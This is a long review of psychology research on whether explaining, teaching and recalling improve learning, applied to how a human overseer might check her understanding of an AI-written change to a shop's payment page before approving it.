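A preference for broad patterns should hurt learning when the patterns have exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this with 240 people who had to learn which of ten vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each vehicle was described by a list of features, such as two doors, vinyl seats and heavy insulation. One feature in each list suggested the climate the vehicle was built for, usually cold for Daxes and hot for Kezes. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so people could always answer correctly by memorising which colours were Daxes and which were Kezes.

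Half of the participants saw ten vehicles that all fit the climate pattern. The other half saw two exceptions among the ten, and these changed from round to round. Participants guessed each vehicle's name, saw the answer, and then either explained it or thought aloud, for up to 15 rounds.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52 percent of the explainers never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster, though the difference could easily be chance. Afterwards, the explainers knew more about which climate features went with each name and less about which colours went with it, even when their pattern had no exceptions.

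A second experiment used people instead of vehicles. The 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity, and some participants saw material with exceptions that made age and personality misleading guides. One group explained each person's behaviour during study, while the comparison group expected to explain it later, so both groups had reason to think that explanations existed. When the material had exceptions, participants who explained during study made more errors, with an effect size of 0.54. They still did worse on the exceptions in the fifth and last round, after seeing the correct answer for each person four times.

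These findings suggest that explaining makes people favor broad patterns, and that this preference produced both the success with the robots and the failure with the vehicles. They fit this account much better than the idea that explaining just makes people pay closer attention or process material more deeply, because closer attention should have helped with the exceptions as well.

Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the harm, and most of what people have to understand at work is very different from a bare list of features. English grammar is a more natural case because it has general rules with many exceptions. Adults learning English as a second language took much longer when researchers asked them to explain correct examples. They became better at stating the general rule but no better at applying it, so a teacher who judged them by their explanations would have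 thought they had made progress.

### What explaining crowds out

Explaining can also draw people towards what they already believe. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues showed 114 five-year-olds evidence that fitted two possible causes. In one study, children who explained what they saw were more likely than children who only reported it to favour the cause that accounted for more of the observations. In another, the explainers favoured the cause that matched their prior knowledge, which is sensible if that knowledge is right but can mislead them otherwise.

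Kuhn and Katz (2009), in *Are Self-Explanations Always Beneficial?*, found a case where self-explanation misled learners. Schoolchildren predicted outcomes in a science task with several possible causes, and some had to explain why they thought each factor would or would not matter. Many of their theories were mistaken. Later, the children who had explained were worse than the others at basing their claims on evidence. They tended to justify a claim by describing how the cause might work, and to ignore whether the outcome had changed when the supposed cause did.

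An overseer could make the same mistake. If she is asked why customers have been complaining about missing parcels, she might give a plausible explanation of how refused cards lead to unshipped orders. After explaining it, she may not check whether the customers who complained had their cards refused.

The question also affects what people neglect. Berthold, Röder and colleagues (2011) taught college students tax law on a computer. Some students took notes, while others answered prompts that asked them to connect each step with the principle behind it. The prompted students wrote more about the principles and understood them better, but they did fewer calculations while studying and were worse at carrying out the procedures. Questions about procedure can instead reduce understanding. Große and Renkl (2006) asked some learners how two solution methods were similar and different, and those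 learners understood the material less well than others who studied it without explaining.

Explaining can also make people remember fewer details. In the first robot experiment, the describers were better than the explainers at telling most of the robots they had studied from similar new ones. But Williams and Lombrozo found no such difference when they compared explaining with thinking aloud or with free study, so describing may have helped memory more than explaining harmed it. In a later experiment by Legare and Lombrozo (2014), preschool children remembered fewer details, such as the colours of objects, when they explained how something worked, but they were better at applying the mechanism to a new task.

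### When there is nothing to infer, or too little to infer it from

Searching for a general principle doesn't help if there isn't one. For instance, people sort animals into species largely by overall resemblance, and no single feature decides every case. An explanation of why one animal belongs to a species may pick out a feature that other members lack. Williams and Lombrozo expected explaining unsystematic material like this to be unhelpful or even harmful, because people would find patterns that weren't there. They offered conspiracy theories as a possible everyday example but hadn't tested it.

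Sometimes a principle exists but the learner doesn't know enough to work it out. Brown and Kane (1988) asked 21 preschool children to explain, and 19 of them produced reasonable explanations. The other two failed to use what they had learned on a new problem. The children who explained learned more than those who were given an explanation. High-school students in an experiment by Cho and Jonassen (2012) had much more trouble explaining biology diagrams. They often gave one-sided or mistaken accounts or made no inference at all, and they learned no more than students who received explanations from an expert.

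Explaining can still be especially useful to people with limited knowledge of a subject, presumably because they have the most gaps to fill. The pupil who explained the septum had never taken a biology course, but she could use what she knew about walls. A learner needs enough knowledge to make the particular inference, but that knowledge can come from any source. Training people to explain, or giving them part of the explanation to complete, can also improve their explanations.

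Explaining may add little after good teaching. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson (2009) studied children solving mathematical equivalence problems such as 7 + 3 + 9 = 7 + __. In one of their experiments, all the children were taught what the equals sign means. Those who then explained solutions did no better than those who spent the same time solving extra problems. The children could already use the principle, so they had little reason to search for it.

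### When the mechanisms predict a gain

Explaining should help when the material follows a principle with few exceptions, the source is sound but leaves the principle unstated, and the learner knows enough to work it out. The question that prompts the explanation has to be about the kind of knowledge the learner will need later. If the first explanation may be wrong, the learner also needs something that would expose the mistake before they act on it, such as further reading, a test or a colleague.

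The change to the shop page meets most of these conditions. It follows a principle that applies to many other pages, and an overseer who has bought things online knows that banks refuse cards. If the AI writes in its summary only that the page now waits, she still has to work out why. She can correct a mistaken explanation by trying a payment with a card she knows the bank will refuse, but she has to do this before approving the change.

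Now suppose the AI has also updated the shop's table of delivery charges for 40 countries. The courier mostly charges more for longer distances, but a few nearby islands are expensive and a few distant countries are cheap because of special contracts. If a colleague asks the overseer to explain the charges, she will probably say that they rise with distance, and she'll be right about most of them. She may then accept a wrong charge for one of the islands because it fits her explanation. Her time would be better spent comparing the table with the courier's price list line by line.

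## Does explaining to someone else teach the explainer more?

Explaining to someone else can teach the explainer more, but mostly if they knew beforehand that they would have to explain. This matters for explain-back checks, in which people usually explain to someone else, such as a nurse or a colleague, and often without warning.

Seneca wrote in the first century that "while we teach, we learn" (Fiorella, 2023, *Learning by Teaching*). Psychologists call this effect learning by teaching, meaning that people gain knowledge of material by preparing to teach it, explaining it to others or answering their questions.

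Bargh and Schul (1980) treated preparing to teach, explaining, and answering questions as separate stages, each of which might help the explainer learn. Suppose an overseer knows that a colleague will ask her about the shop page at four o'clock. She may read the change more carefully that morning. At four she has to put her explanation into words, and the colleague may then ask what happens if the bank never replies. Studies of tutoring in schools can't show which stage teaches the tutor most, because tutors usually do all three, so researchers have tried to study them one at a time.

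### Preparing to teach

To study the effect of preparation alone, researchers tell people that they will have to teach but never ask them to do it. Researchers call people's belief that they will teach "teaching expectancy".

Nestojko and colleagues (2014) gave 56 undergraduates ten minutes to read a passage about a film that misrepresented the Crimean War. Half of the students expected a test, and half expected to teach the passage to another participant. After the students had spent 25 minutes on an unrelated task, the experimenters told those expecting to teach that their pupil had not turned up, and everyone took the same tests. The students who had expected to teach recalled 17 percent of the passage's ideas, compared with 13 percent for the others, an effect size of 0.56. Their recall also followed the structure of the passage more closely. In a second experiment, with 44 students and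 a textbook passage about the brain, those who expected to teach did somewhat better on the main points ($d = 0.45$, marginally significant) and no better on details.

Both experiments tested students on information stated in the passage. Guerrero and Wiley (2021), in *Expecting to Teach Affects Learning During Study of Expository Texts*, therefore see them as evidence about memory for a text, but as little evidence about comprehension. An older experiment by Benware and Deci (1984) found that students who expected to teach gave better answers to conceptual questions. But those students had read a 25-page article at home over a two-week break, and they may have done better simply because they spent longer on it.

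Guerrero and Wiley gave 206 undergraduates ten minutes with a short text on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch a bystander hears as an ambulance drives past, and tested memory and comprehension separately. The memory questions could be answered from a single sentence of the text, while the comprehension questions required students to combine sentences or apply them to a new situation. Students who expected to teach did better overall, with an effect size of roughly 0.3, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on the type of question. Only two students wrote down any idea in their notes that was not in the text. Expecting to teach seems to have made students work harder on the text, but their notes gave little evidence that they went beyond it.

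*Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching* (2018), Keiichi Kobayashi's meta-analysis of 28 studies, put the average effect of preparing to teach at $g = 0.35$. At that effect size, the average person who prepared to teach would outscore about 64 percent of those who only studied.

Some students gain nothing from preparing to teach. Renkl (1995) found no benefit for students who expected to teach worked examples in probability, and many of them said the prospect made them anxious. Fukaya (2013) found a benefit only among students inclined to prepare explanations that connected the material with what they already knew. Students who thought of an explanation as a summary presumably didn't make those connections.

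### Giving the explanation

Fiorella and Mayer (2013) tested whether students learn more by teaching than by only preparing to teach. University students studied a lesson on the Doppler effect in one of three groups. The first group expected a test. The second expected to teach but never did. The third expected to teach and then gave a short lecture to a video camera, as if to a student who didn't know the material.

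When the test came straight away, the students who had only prepared did better than those who had expected a test ($d = 0.59$). So did the students who had taught ($d = 0.82$), but they were not significantly ahead of those who had only prepared. In a second experiment the test came a week later. By then the benefit of preparing had disappeared, and only the students who had taught were ahead, with $d = 0.79$. (Published accounts disagree about whom they were ahead of by that much. Fiorella (2013), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy*, gives 0.79 as their lead over students who had only prepared. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, give it as their lead over students who had expected a test.)

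Fiorella suggests that preparing to teach helps people take in the main points of a lesson, which is enough for a test on the same day, while teaching makes them work out how the points fit together, giving them an understanding that lasts longer. A simpler explanation is that the students who gave a lecture spent more time on the Doppler effect than those who didn't. Fiorella and Mayer (2014), in *Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching*, partly ruled this out by having other students restudy the lesson instead of teaching it. On a delayed test, students who had prepared to teach and then taught still did better than those who restudied, with an effect size of 0.56 in Lachner's review.

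Guerrero and Wiley, however, found no sign that the benefit of preparing to teach had shrunk after a week. They used the same Doppler text and tested half of their students after that delay. But the students who expected to teach could have spent part of the week rehearsing. They went home without having taught, and when they came back the experimenters told them to answer some questions "before teaching the other student", so they may still have been expecting to teach.

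Hoogerheide and colleagues (2014) also found that teaching helped more than preparing alone. Secondary-school pupils who explained a lesson on video, about judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, did better on new problems than pupils who had only prepared (effect size 0.75). But the review by Lachner and colleagues lists many experiments in which teaching on camera made no significant difference, including one on critical thinking with future teachers. Others involved golf putting and basketball free throws, where explaining a movement may do little to improve it.

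In Kobayashi's meta-analysis of 28 studies, preparing and then teaching had an average effect of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for preparing alone. A newer meta-analysis, Kobayashi (2024), measured the difference more directly by pooling 14 studies in which everyone expected to teach but only some did. Those who taught learned more, with $g = 0.38$ and a margin of error from 0.17 to 0.60. Teaching therefore appears to add to the benefit of preparing, although some of the added benefit may come from having to recall the material.

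### Explaining without warning

The same 2024 meta-analysis, which covered 39 studies in all, compared people who taught with people who only studied and did not expect to teach. Those who studied expecting to teach, and then taught, learned more than those who only studied ($g = 0.48$). The most important result for explain-back checks concerns people who studied without expecting to teach and then had to. On average, they learned about as much as those who only studied ($g = -0.02$, with a margin of error from $-0.14$ to 0.11).

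An earlier analysis by Kobayashi found a small benefit of 0.23 for people who taught without warning, but it was based on only two experiments. The newer estimate is more reliable, but it compares studies that gave a warning with different studies that didn't, and those may differ in other ways. Kobayashi checked two possible differences, the quality of the study technique in the comparison group and whether people taught in writing, and neither explained the gap.

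Suppose Ana reads a change to the shop page expecting only to click "approve", and a colleague then asks her to explain it. These results suggest that she will learn little from explaining it. That is useful if the colleague wants to measure how well Ana usually understands what she approves, because the check is unlikely to change her understanding much. But it probably comes too late to improve her understanding, because it would have helped her to know while reading that she would have to explain the change.

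This is consistent with the research on self-explanation. The biology pupils knew as they read each sentence that they would have to explain it, and they had the text in front of them. In the teaching studies, people usually didn't find out they would have to explain until they had finished studying. If Ana can reopen the code and work through it again while she explains, her situation is more like the biology pupils', and she may learn more.

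Warning overseers that a colleague may ask them to explain any approval could also help with changes that nobody ends up asking about. The warning gives them a reason to prepare for every change, and preparing had a benefit of its own in the experiments. The effect would probably be smaller than in those experiments, where people thought they would definitely have to teach. An overseer who expects to explain one change in ten may risk not preparing.

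### Tutors who only summarise

Even people who have time to prepare may explain in a way that teaches them little. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi (2007) reviewed research on students who tutor other students and estimated that tutoring improves the tutors' own learning by an average effect size of about 0.35. They called this "rather modest" and looked for the reason in what tutors do during a session.

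Roscoe and Chi distinguished two ways of explaining. In knowledge-building, tutors check their own understanding, draw inferences and correct the errors they find. In knowledge-telling, they only restate what the source says. The overseer who says that the page "waits until the bank has replied" is knowledge-telling. Roscoe and Chi found that tutors tend strongly towards knowledge-telling, even after training, though only six of the studies they found had recorded both what the tutors did and what the tutors learned.

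The type of training seems to affect how much the explainer learns. Fuchs and colleagues (1997) taught some children in the second to fourth grades to explain the ideas behind mathematics problems to their classmates, using examples and asking about each step. Other children learned only how to correct a classmate's mistakes. The first group later explained ideas more often, lectured less, and improved more in mathematics themselves.

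Knowledge-telling was common in Roscoe and Chi (2004), *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, an experiment in which undergraduates read a text about the human eye and later taught it for half an hour without any training. Seven taught another student face to face, and ten recorded a lesson on video. The researchers divided each session into episodes. Plain summaries of the text made up 43 percent of episodes in the face-to-face sessions and 56 percent of those on video. Tutors tried to make sense of something they had not understood in 12 percent of the face-to-face episodes and 2 percent of those on video.

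Tutors who did more sense-making also learned more, but how much they summarised was not significantly related to their learning. The study had 17 tutors and did not assign them to either activity, so it can't show that sense-making caused the learning. The result fits research on self-explanation, in which the comments associated with learning were those that added something to the text.

Noticing a gap in one's own understanding isn't enough either. Roscoe (2014), in *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching*, found that many tutors often checked whether they understood the material but still mostly summarised it. They had more trouble responding to their confusion than noticing it. An overseer may likewise realise while explaining that she doesn't know what the page does after a refusal, and carry on without finding out.

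### What a pupil's questions add

In the experiment on the eye, the face-to-face tutors learned more than those who recorded a video. The tutors averaged 33 points on a test of definitions, and the video group averaged 21. On questions that also required applying the material, the tutors averaged 28 points and the video group 20, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The pupils' questions may explain part of this. One tutor explained, from the text, that the eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it because that area has no receptors. The pupil then asked how the blind spot affects vision. The tutor went beyond the text, working out that light landing there goes unseen and comparing the blind spot to the area behind a car that a driver can't see in the mirror.

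Over the seven sessions, pupils asked 240 questions about the material. Roscoe and Chi classed 88 of them as "deep", meaning that the question contained an inference or needed one for an answer. Tutors gave a deep answer to 41 percent of the deep questions and to 14 percent of the others. They also commented on their own understanding about twice as often when answering deep questions. Pupils prompted most returns to a topic for further examination, whereas tutors mostly introduced new topics.

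The questions were not assigned at random, so a tutor who explained well may have drawn better questions from the pupil. Kobayashi (2021) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which teaching followed by questions and answers led to more learning than teaching without them.

The overseer misses this benefit if the colleague just listens and nods, or asks only for facts in the AI's summary. To answer a question like "What would the customer see if the connection dropped?", the overseer has to work something out.

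### Is it better to explain to oneself?

The experiment on the eye seems to have been part of a larger study, which Roscoe and Chi (2008) reported in *Tutor learning*. A third group in that study explained the text to themselves and learned the most. Lachner's review gives effect sizes for comprehension of 1.13 in favour of self-explainers over tutors with a pupil present, and 1.64 over tutors who talked to a camera.

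These differences are very large, but the groups were small, so the true figures could be much lower. Roscoe and Chi also let the tutors study the text without knowing they would have to teach it, to separate the effects of teaching from those of preparing to teach. The tutors were therefore in the same position as Ana, and the 2024 meta-analysis suggests that such people gain little.

People who had a chance to prepare have sometimes learned more from explaining to someone else than to themselves. Coleman, Brown and Rivkin (1997) told students in advance whether they would explain scientific texts to a partner or to themselves. Those who explained to a partner did better on both similar and less similar new problems. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues (2008) found that four- and five-year-olds did better on a new problem after explaining solutions to their mothers than after explaining them to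 themselves.

Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, noticed this pattern and suggested that people learn more from explaining to others than to themselves only if they can prepare for it. The guess is reasonable, but it is based on five studies that also differed in the learners' age, the material and the type of audience. In another experiment, Lachner and colleagues found that writing explanations for oneself led to better transfer than writing them for an imaginary student (effect size 0.59), but they found no difference in a companion experiment. An imaginary student never replies, so writing for one may offer few of the advantages of an audience.

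### Help and pressure from an audience

Kobayashi also compared face-to-face teaching with indirect teaching, such as recording a video, across the studies available by 2019:

| What people did | Number of comparisons | Effect size ($g$) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to teach on video or in writing, but did not teach | 18 | 0.27 |
| Prepared to teach face to face, but did not teach | 10 | 0.50 |
| Prepared to teach on video or in writing, then did so | 12 | 0.48 |
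| Prepared to teach face to face, then did so | 4 | 0.84 |

All of these effects are relative to people who studied without expecting to teach. The 0.84 is uncertain because it comes from only four comparisons, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. Kobayashi found only two experiments that directly compared face-to-face and indirect teaching. Both favoured face-to-face teaching, and in one of them nobody asked or answered any questions.

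Questions therefore can't be the whole reason an audience helps. They also can't explain why merely expecting to meet a pupil has a larger effect than expecting to record a video, since no questions have been asked yet. Kobayashi proposes that teachers also learn from seeing what their pupils understand, and that meeting a pupil makes people more motivated to study. The evidence on motivation is mixed. Benware and Deci found that students who expected to teach were more interested in the material, but several later studies did not.

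An audience can also make people nervous. Lachner and colleagues describe two unpublished experiments in which Hoogerheide, Renkl and others had students explain worked examples about electric circuits on video. When the video was meant for a real student, the explainers did worse on later tests than people who had restudied the examples, with effect sizes of 0.70 and 0.60. In the first experiment, they were also more physically aroused. *"Teaching" Helps Students Learn*, an article on the education site Learning and the Brain, reports another experiment in which students taught either a camera or live peers. Those who taught the camera felt less stress, gave much more thorough explanations and did better on tests of memory and transfer.

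This seems to conflict with the experiment on the eye, where tutors with a live pupil learned more than those who talked to a camera. A likely reason is that the pupils in that experiment asked dozens of questions per session, while the live peers in the later one seem mainly to have watched, which adds pressure but no questions. Being able to interact doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In Wang and colleagues (2021), students who only imagined teaching learned more than students who taught a peer and could discuss the material.

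An overseer explaining a change to her manager is probably under more pressure than any of these students. If she thinks a poor explanation will count against her, she may well use the safest sentences from the AI's summary.

### Working harder for a computer pupil

A computer program can act as the pupil without the pressure. In Betty's Brain, developed by a group at Vanderbilt University, children teach a cartoon character named Betty by drawing a map of concepts and the links between them. For example, a child learning about river ecology might draw one link to show that fish use up oxygen and another to show that algae produce it. Betty then answers questions by following the links. If a link is missing or backwards, she gives a wrong answer or none at all, and fails her quiz. The child has to find the mistake, correct the map and let Betty try again.

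Teaching Betty, a simulated pupil, lets children test their own mental models. Biswas and colleagues (2005) found that students who taught Betty developed a better-connected understanding of river ecology than students who used the same system without a pupil to teach.

Chase and colleagues (2009) used Betty's Brain to study what they named the protégé effect, the finding that learners work harder, and often learn more, for a pupil they teach than for themselves. All the students in their experiments used the same software, but some believed that the character was their pupil and others believed that it represented themselves. The students with a pupil spent more time on activities such as reading and learned more. In the first study, with eighth-graders learning biology, the benefit was greatest for children who had been doing less well at school.

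In a second study, Chase and colleagues asked fifth-graders to think aloud as they worked. Children with a pupil talked about the character as if it had thoughts and was partly responsible for its answers. They were also more willing to acknowledge mistakes and look for their causes. The researchers proposed that children felt responsible for their pupil, saw its knowledge as something they could improve, and found its failures less painful than their own would have been. This last effect might be useful in a check, because an overseer may find it easier to look for a mistake in what a pupil has concluded from her explanation than to admit that she doesn't understand the change herself.

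Children who taught a character also read more, so the extra time may account for much of the gain, as in the biology experiment. This hardly matters to a teacher, since getting children to read willingly is worthwhile in itself. But an overseer with ten minutes for each change can't study for longer, so she might gain less.

### Teaching a language model

Earlier computer pupils could respond only in fixed ways. *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025), a study of music education, points out that people can teach language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in ordinary conversation. Researchers have since tried language-model pupils in several subjects. *Chrysalis* (2025) describes a system built to compare teaching an AI with learning passively from one, and cites earlier work in which teaching a language model improved people's learning.

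*Learning by Teaching* (2025) tested the idea in a university computing course. Students taught a language model as part of four assignments, and the researchers compared their marks with those of students in previous years, using only coursework that had stayed the same. The new group had about 49 to 80 students, depending on the piece of work, and the earlier groups had 133 to 237. Assignment and project marks rose by a statistically significant amount. Exam marks also rose, but that increase could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.69$).

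The researchers suggest that four assignments were too few to affect the exams, which cover a whole course. That is possible, but students in different years can differ in many ways, including in the AI tools they have at home. Better chatbots would probably raise marks on assignments and projects more than on exams, even if teaching the model had no effect. A much better test would randomly assign students in the same year either to teach the model or to spend the same time on ordinary exercises.

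*Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026) applies learning by teaching to vocabulary. Vocabulary is a hard case for the method because there is usually little to infer from a word's meaning. In his chapter, Fiorella recommends learning by teaching for material such as how a system works, and doubts that it helps as much with isolated facts such as foreign words.

Language models also have a drawback that Betty didn't have, because they can usually answer questions about the material before anyone teaches them. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the pupil is too competent, people may stop explaining and checking and just accept its answers. The paper removes selected knowledge from a model so that the model can relearn it from the person teaching it. Betty was useful because she answered only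 from what the child had drawn, so a gap in the child's understanding led to a wrong answer on Betty's quiz. If an overseer explains the shop page to the AI that wrote it and leaves out the refused cards, the AI can fill in the gap, and she and her colleague may both miss the omission.

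## Is the benefit of explaining only the benefit of recalling?

Explaining probably has benefits beyond those of recall, but recall may account for a good part of the benefit when people explain from memory. In most of the experiments on teaching, students put the lesson away before they taught it. They had to remember the material to explain it, and remembering something makes it easier to remember again. They might have learned just as much by writing down what they remembered, without explaining it.

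If explaining helped only because it involves recall, a manager wouldn't need to ask an overseer why the shop page has to wait for the bank. The manager could just have her close the window and write down what the change does. Even a bare restatement from memory would help her, while a much better explanation would do little if she worked it out with the code on the screen.

### Learning by remembering

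Retrieval practice means recalling material from memory, which helps people remember it later. *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke in which one group of students read a short text in four study periods. Another group read it in one period and spent the other three writing down as much as they could remember, without seeing the text again or receiving corrections. The students who only read the text remembered more after five minutes, but those who practiced recalling it remembered more after a week, although they had spent only a quarter as long reading.

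A meta-analysis by Rowland (2014) found the same advantage across 159 comparisons, with an average effect of $g = 0.50$ over rereading. The effect was 0.41 when the final test came within a day and 0.69 when the test came later.

Psychologists still disagree about why recalling something helps people remember it later. One theory is that searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, and these ideas later serve as extra reminders of the answer. Another is that people think back to the occasion when they learned something, and so link the memory to the present occasion as well.

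### Teaching with and without notes

Koh, Lee and Lim (2018), in *The learning benefits of teaching*, tested whether recall could explain why teaching helps the teacher. They gave 124 students ten minutes to study a text on the Doppler effect, which none of them knew about. All the students expected to teach it afterwards without notes. The researchers then divided them into four groups, which spent the next five minutes differently:

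- One group taught the material to a camera without notes, with a blank flip chart to draw on.
- Another taught it from a script, which they read out word for word while referring to figures already drawn on a whiteboard.
- A third group didn't teach, but wrote down everything they could remember.
- The last group did multiplication problems.

A week later, the students took a surprise test with six questions that asked them to explain the main ideas. Those who had taught without notes did better than the arithmetic group (effect size 0.84), as did those who had only recalled the text (0.91). Both groups also did better than the students who had taught from the script (0.58 and 0.65, respectively). Koh and colleagues concluded that recall possibly causes the benefit of teaching.

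The result is striking because the students who wrote down what they remembered had no audience, real or imagined, and were not asked to explain anything. But with only about 31 students in each group, the margin of error on the comparison between teaching and recall is about 0.5 in either direction, so teaching could still be moderately better or worse than recall.

The group with the script is also a poor test of explaining without recall. In their review, Lachner and colleagues point out that reading a script aloud involves little or no recall or explaining, so the lack of either could explain the group's low scores. It would have been a better test if these students had composed their own explanations with the text in front of them.

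Jarrett (2018), in *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective*, raises the further objection that every group had expected to teach. Preparing to teach is itself beneficial, and students who had planned an explanation may have written down that plan when asked to recall the text. Without the preparation, they might not have matched the students who taught. The arithmetic group had prepared too, so preparation can't explain why the other groups outperformed it. The experiment therefore suggests that once people have prepared an explanation, recalling the material may be about as useful as delivering the explanation.

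### Three tests of the recall hypothesis

Kobayashi (2022), in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching*, argues that even a better experiment comparing explaining with recalling may not settle the question. Suppose explaining from memory worked better than recalling alone. The hypothesis would still hold if recall works by bringing related ideas to mind, because explaining might simply be a more effective kind of recall. But if recall works by linking a memory to a new occasion, the extra benefit would have to come from something else, and the hypothesis would be wrong. Kobayashi therefore proposes three other tests.

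One test is whether explaining beats rereading, as recall does. Explaining aloud has done so in several experiments, but explaining in writing often has not. This difference is some evidence against the hypothesis that explaining helps only through recall, because there is no evidence that recall works better aloud than on paper.

If explaining helps because it involves recall, it should help more with the book closed than open, since people generally learn more from recall when it is harder, provided they succeed. In 2022 Kobayashi knew of no data on this. Sibley, Fiorella and Lachner (2022), in *It's better when I see it*, reported that students benefit more from teaching with the book open. Their finding counts against the hypothesis unless the closed-book students had forgotten too much to explain the material well, an exception Kobayashi allows for.

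The last test concerns what people add to the material, such as examples, analogies and inferences. Students who put more of these into their explanations tend to learn more. If explaining and recalling work in the same way, students who only write down what they remember should also learn more when they add more. No study had compared explaining and recalling in this respect. One experiment with a lecture video found that students learned more from recall when they elaborated more, but it differed in too many ways from the studies of teaching to be compared with them.

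Kobayashi's answer to whether the hypothesis passes the three tests was "No", though largely because so much of the evidence was missing.

### What explaining adds

The clearest evidence that explaining has benefits beyond recall comes from people who could see the material as they explained it. The pupils in the biology experiment could, so recall can't account for much of their lead over the pupils who only read, though longer study may account for some of it. Hoogerheide, Renkl and colleagues (2019) likewise found that students learned more by teaching worked examples about electric circuits than by restudying them, although the students who taught could look at the examples.

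Experiments in which everyone works from memory have had less consistent results. In *Learning by explaining orally or in written form?*, Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2020) had 115 students read an easy text and a difficult one. Then some explained the text aloud to an imaginary student, some explained it in writing, and some only recalled it. With the easy text, the three groups did about equally well. With the difficult text, on immunology, the students who explained did better on transfer questions than those who only recalled ($d = 0.36$), and explaining aloud worked better than explaining in writing.

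We would expect this if explaining helps by filling gaps, since an easy text leaves few to fill. But the same group published another experiment with an immunology text the following year and found no significant difference between explaining and recalling.

Other results are also mixed. Kobayashi lists several experiments that found no significant difference, with effects ranging from 0.47 in favour of recall to 0.28 in favour of explaining. Others found effects of 0.36 to 1.10 in favour of explaining.

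The difference between explaining and recalling may well be small, and if it is, small experiments are bound to disagree about it. Russ, Sibley and colleagues (2025), in *Does distributing non-interactive teaching contribute to learning?*, describe even the overall benefit of explaining to an imaginary student as modest and variable. If explaining were better than recall by an effect size of 0.2, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

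### Explaining to Martina

In *Learning by writing explanations*, Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2020) compared explaining for oneself, explaining for someone else, and recall. In their first experiment, 147 students who weren't studying medicine read a 648-word article about endocarditis, an inflammation of the heart's inner lining. After putting the article away, some wrote an explanation for an imaginary trainee nurse, some wrote one for themselves, some wrote down everything they could remember, and the rest solved puzzles.

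The four groups, including the students who had solved puzzles, did almost equally well on the test that followed. They averaged between 44 and 46 percent on questions about the article and between 28 and 34 percent on transfer questions, and none of the differences was significant.

The students' texts suggest a reason. The students rarely connected the article to something they already knew, for instance by comparing the heart to a motor. The researchers counted only about one such connection for every twenty explanations. The explanations covered about a third of the article's main ideas, as did the texts by students who were only recalling it. The researchers had asked for three different activities, but in all of them the students seem to have mostly written down the little they remembered. They had known almost nothing about endocarditis beforehand and had little to connect it to.

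The second experiment used material closer to what the participants knew. Fifty trainee teachers prepared for a course on educational technology by reading four texts at home, each about 17 pages long. Each trainee did a different one of four things after each text: explained it to Martina (now a fellow student), explained it to themselves, recalled it, or went straight to the test. This design compares each trainee with themselves, so differences in ability matter much less.

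| After reading, the trainees | Average score on transfer questions |
|---|---|
| Explained the text to themselves | 62% |
| Explained it to Martina | 47% |
| Did nothing more | 47% |
| Recalled it | 42% |

Self-explanation was better than recall, with an effect size of 0.88, and better than no further activity, with an effect size of 0.59. The differences were not significant on questions about the concepts in the texts.

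This is good evidence that explaining can improve transfer in a way that recall doesn't, at least for people who know something about the subject. But explaining to Martina was no better than doing nothing, so explaining may not always help. The trainees also took each test right after the activity, when recall tends to help least. Those who recalled might have caught up if they had been tested a week later.

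### Recall can improve comprehension too

Like explaining, recall can build understanding, not just memory. Karpicke reviews many experiments in which recall helped people answer questions that went beyond the text. In one, Butler (2010) had students either reread texts three times or take three short tests on them, with feedback. A week later, the students who had taken the tests did better on new questions that all required inferences.

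Recall has even beaten concept mapping, an activity that is supposed to build understanding. Karpicke and Blunt (2011) had some students draw a concept map of a text while looking at it and had others recall the text. After a week, the students who had recalled it did better both on questions about what the text said and on questions that required inference. Remembering more of the text makes more inferences possible, because a person can't combine two facts if she has forgotten one of them.

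It is uncertain whether adding explaining to recall helps. Hinze and colleagues (2013) found that students who constructed explanations while recalling a text did better on a later test with inference questions than students who only recalled it. Smith and colleagues (2016) found no such benefit.

Researchers also disagree about whether recall helps people learn complex material. Van Gog and Sweller (2015) argued that it doesn't help when each idea depends on several others, as in most computer code. Karpicke replies that many studies have found benefits with complex lessons, and that the worked-example studies Van Gog and Sweller cited never compared simple material with complex material. The experiment with the difficult immunology text doesn't settle this. Students who explained the text did better than those who recalled it, but there was no group that did neither, so recall may still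 have helped.

Larsen, Butler and Roediger (2013) tested both activities in the same study. Medical students learned four topics in neurology, and for each topic they either restudied the material or recalled it, with or without explaining it to themselves. Six months later, both recall and explaining had helped, and students did better when they combined the two, but recall accounted for about four times as much of the variation in scores as explaining did. This suggests that each activity contributes separately and that recall matters more over a long period.

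### Explaining with the source visible or hidden

An overseer who explains a change with the AI's output on the screen can make inferences from it but hardly has to recall anything. If the output is hidden, she has to recall it and make her inferences only from what she remembers.

For a decision she makes once, it is probably better to leave the code visible. She needs to understand the change only for the next few minutes, so the long-term benefit of recall is of little use to her. She also needs to check her explanation against the code. If she explains the faulty version of the shop page from memory, she may say that it waits for the bank's approval, and she couldn't notice that the code never checks for it. With the code open, she can look for the line that should distinguish an approval from a refusal. A colleague could still hide the AI's summary so that she can't just repeat it.

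If she has to maintain the page, she also needs to remember the change long after approving it, so that she knows where to look when something goes wrong. She should remember it better if she explains it with the code hidden. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2008), students who answered questions about a text with the text open forgot more over the next week than those who answered from memory. Blunt and Karpicke (2014) found that students also learned more from concept maps when they drew them without the text.

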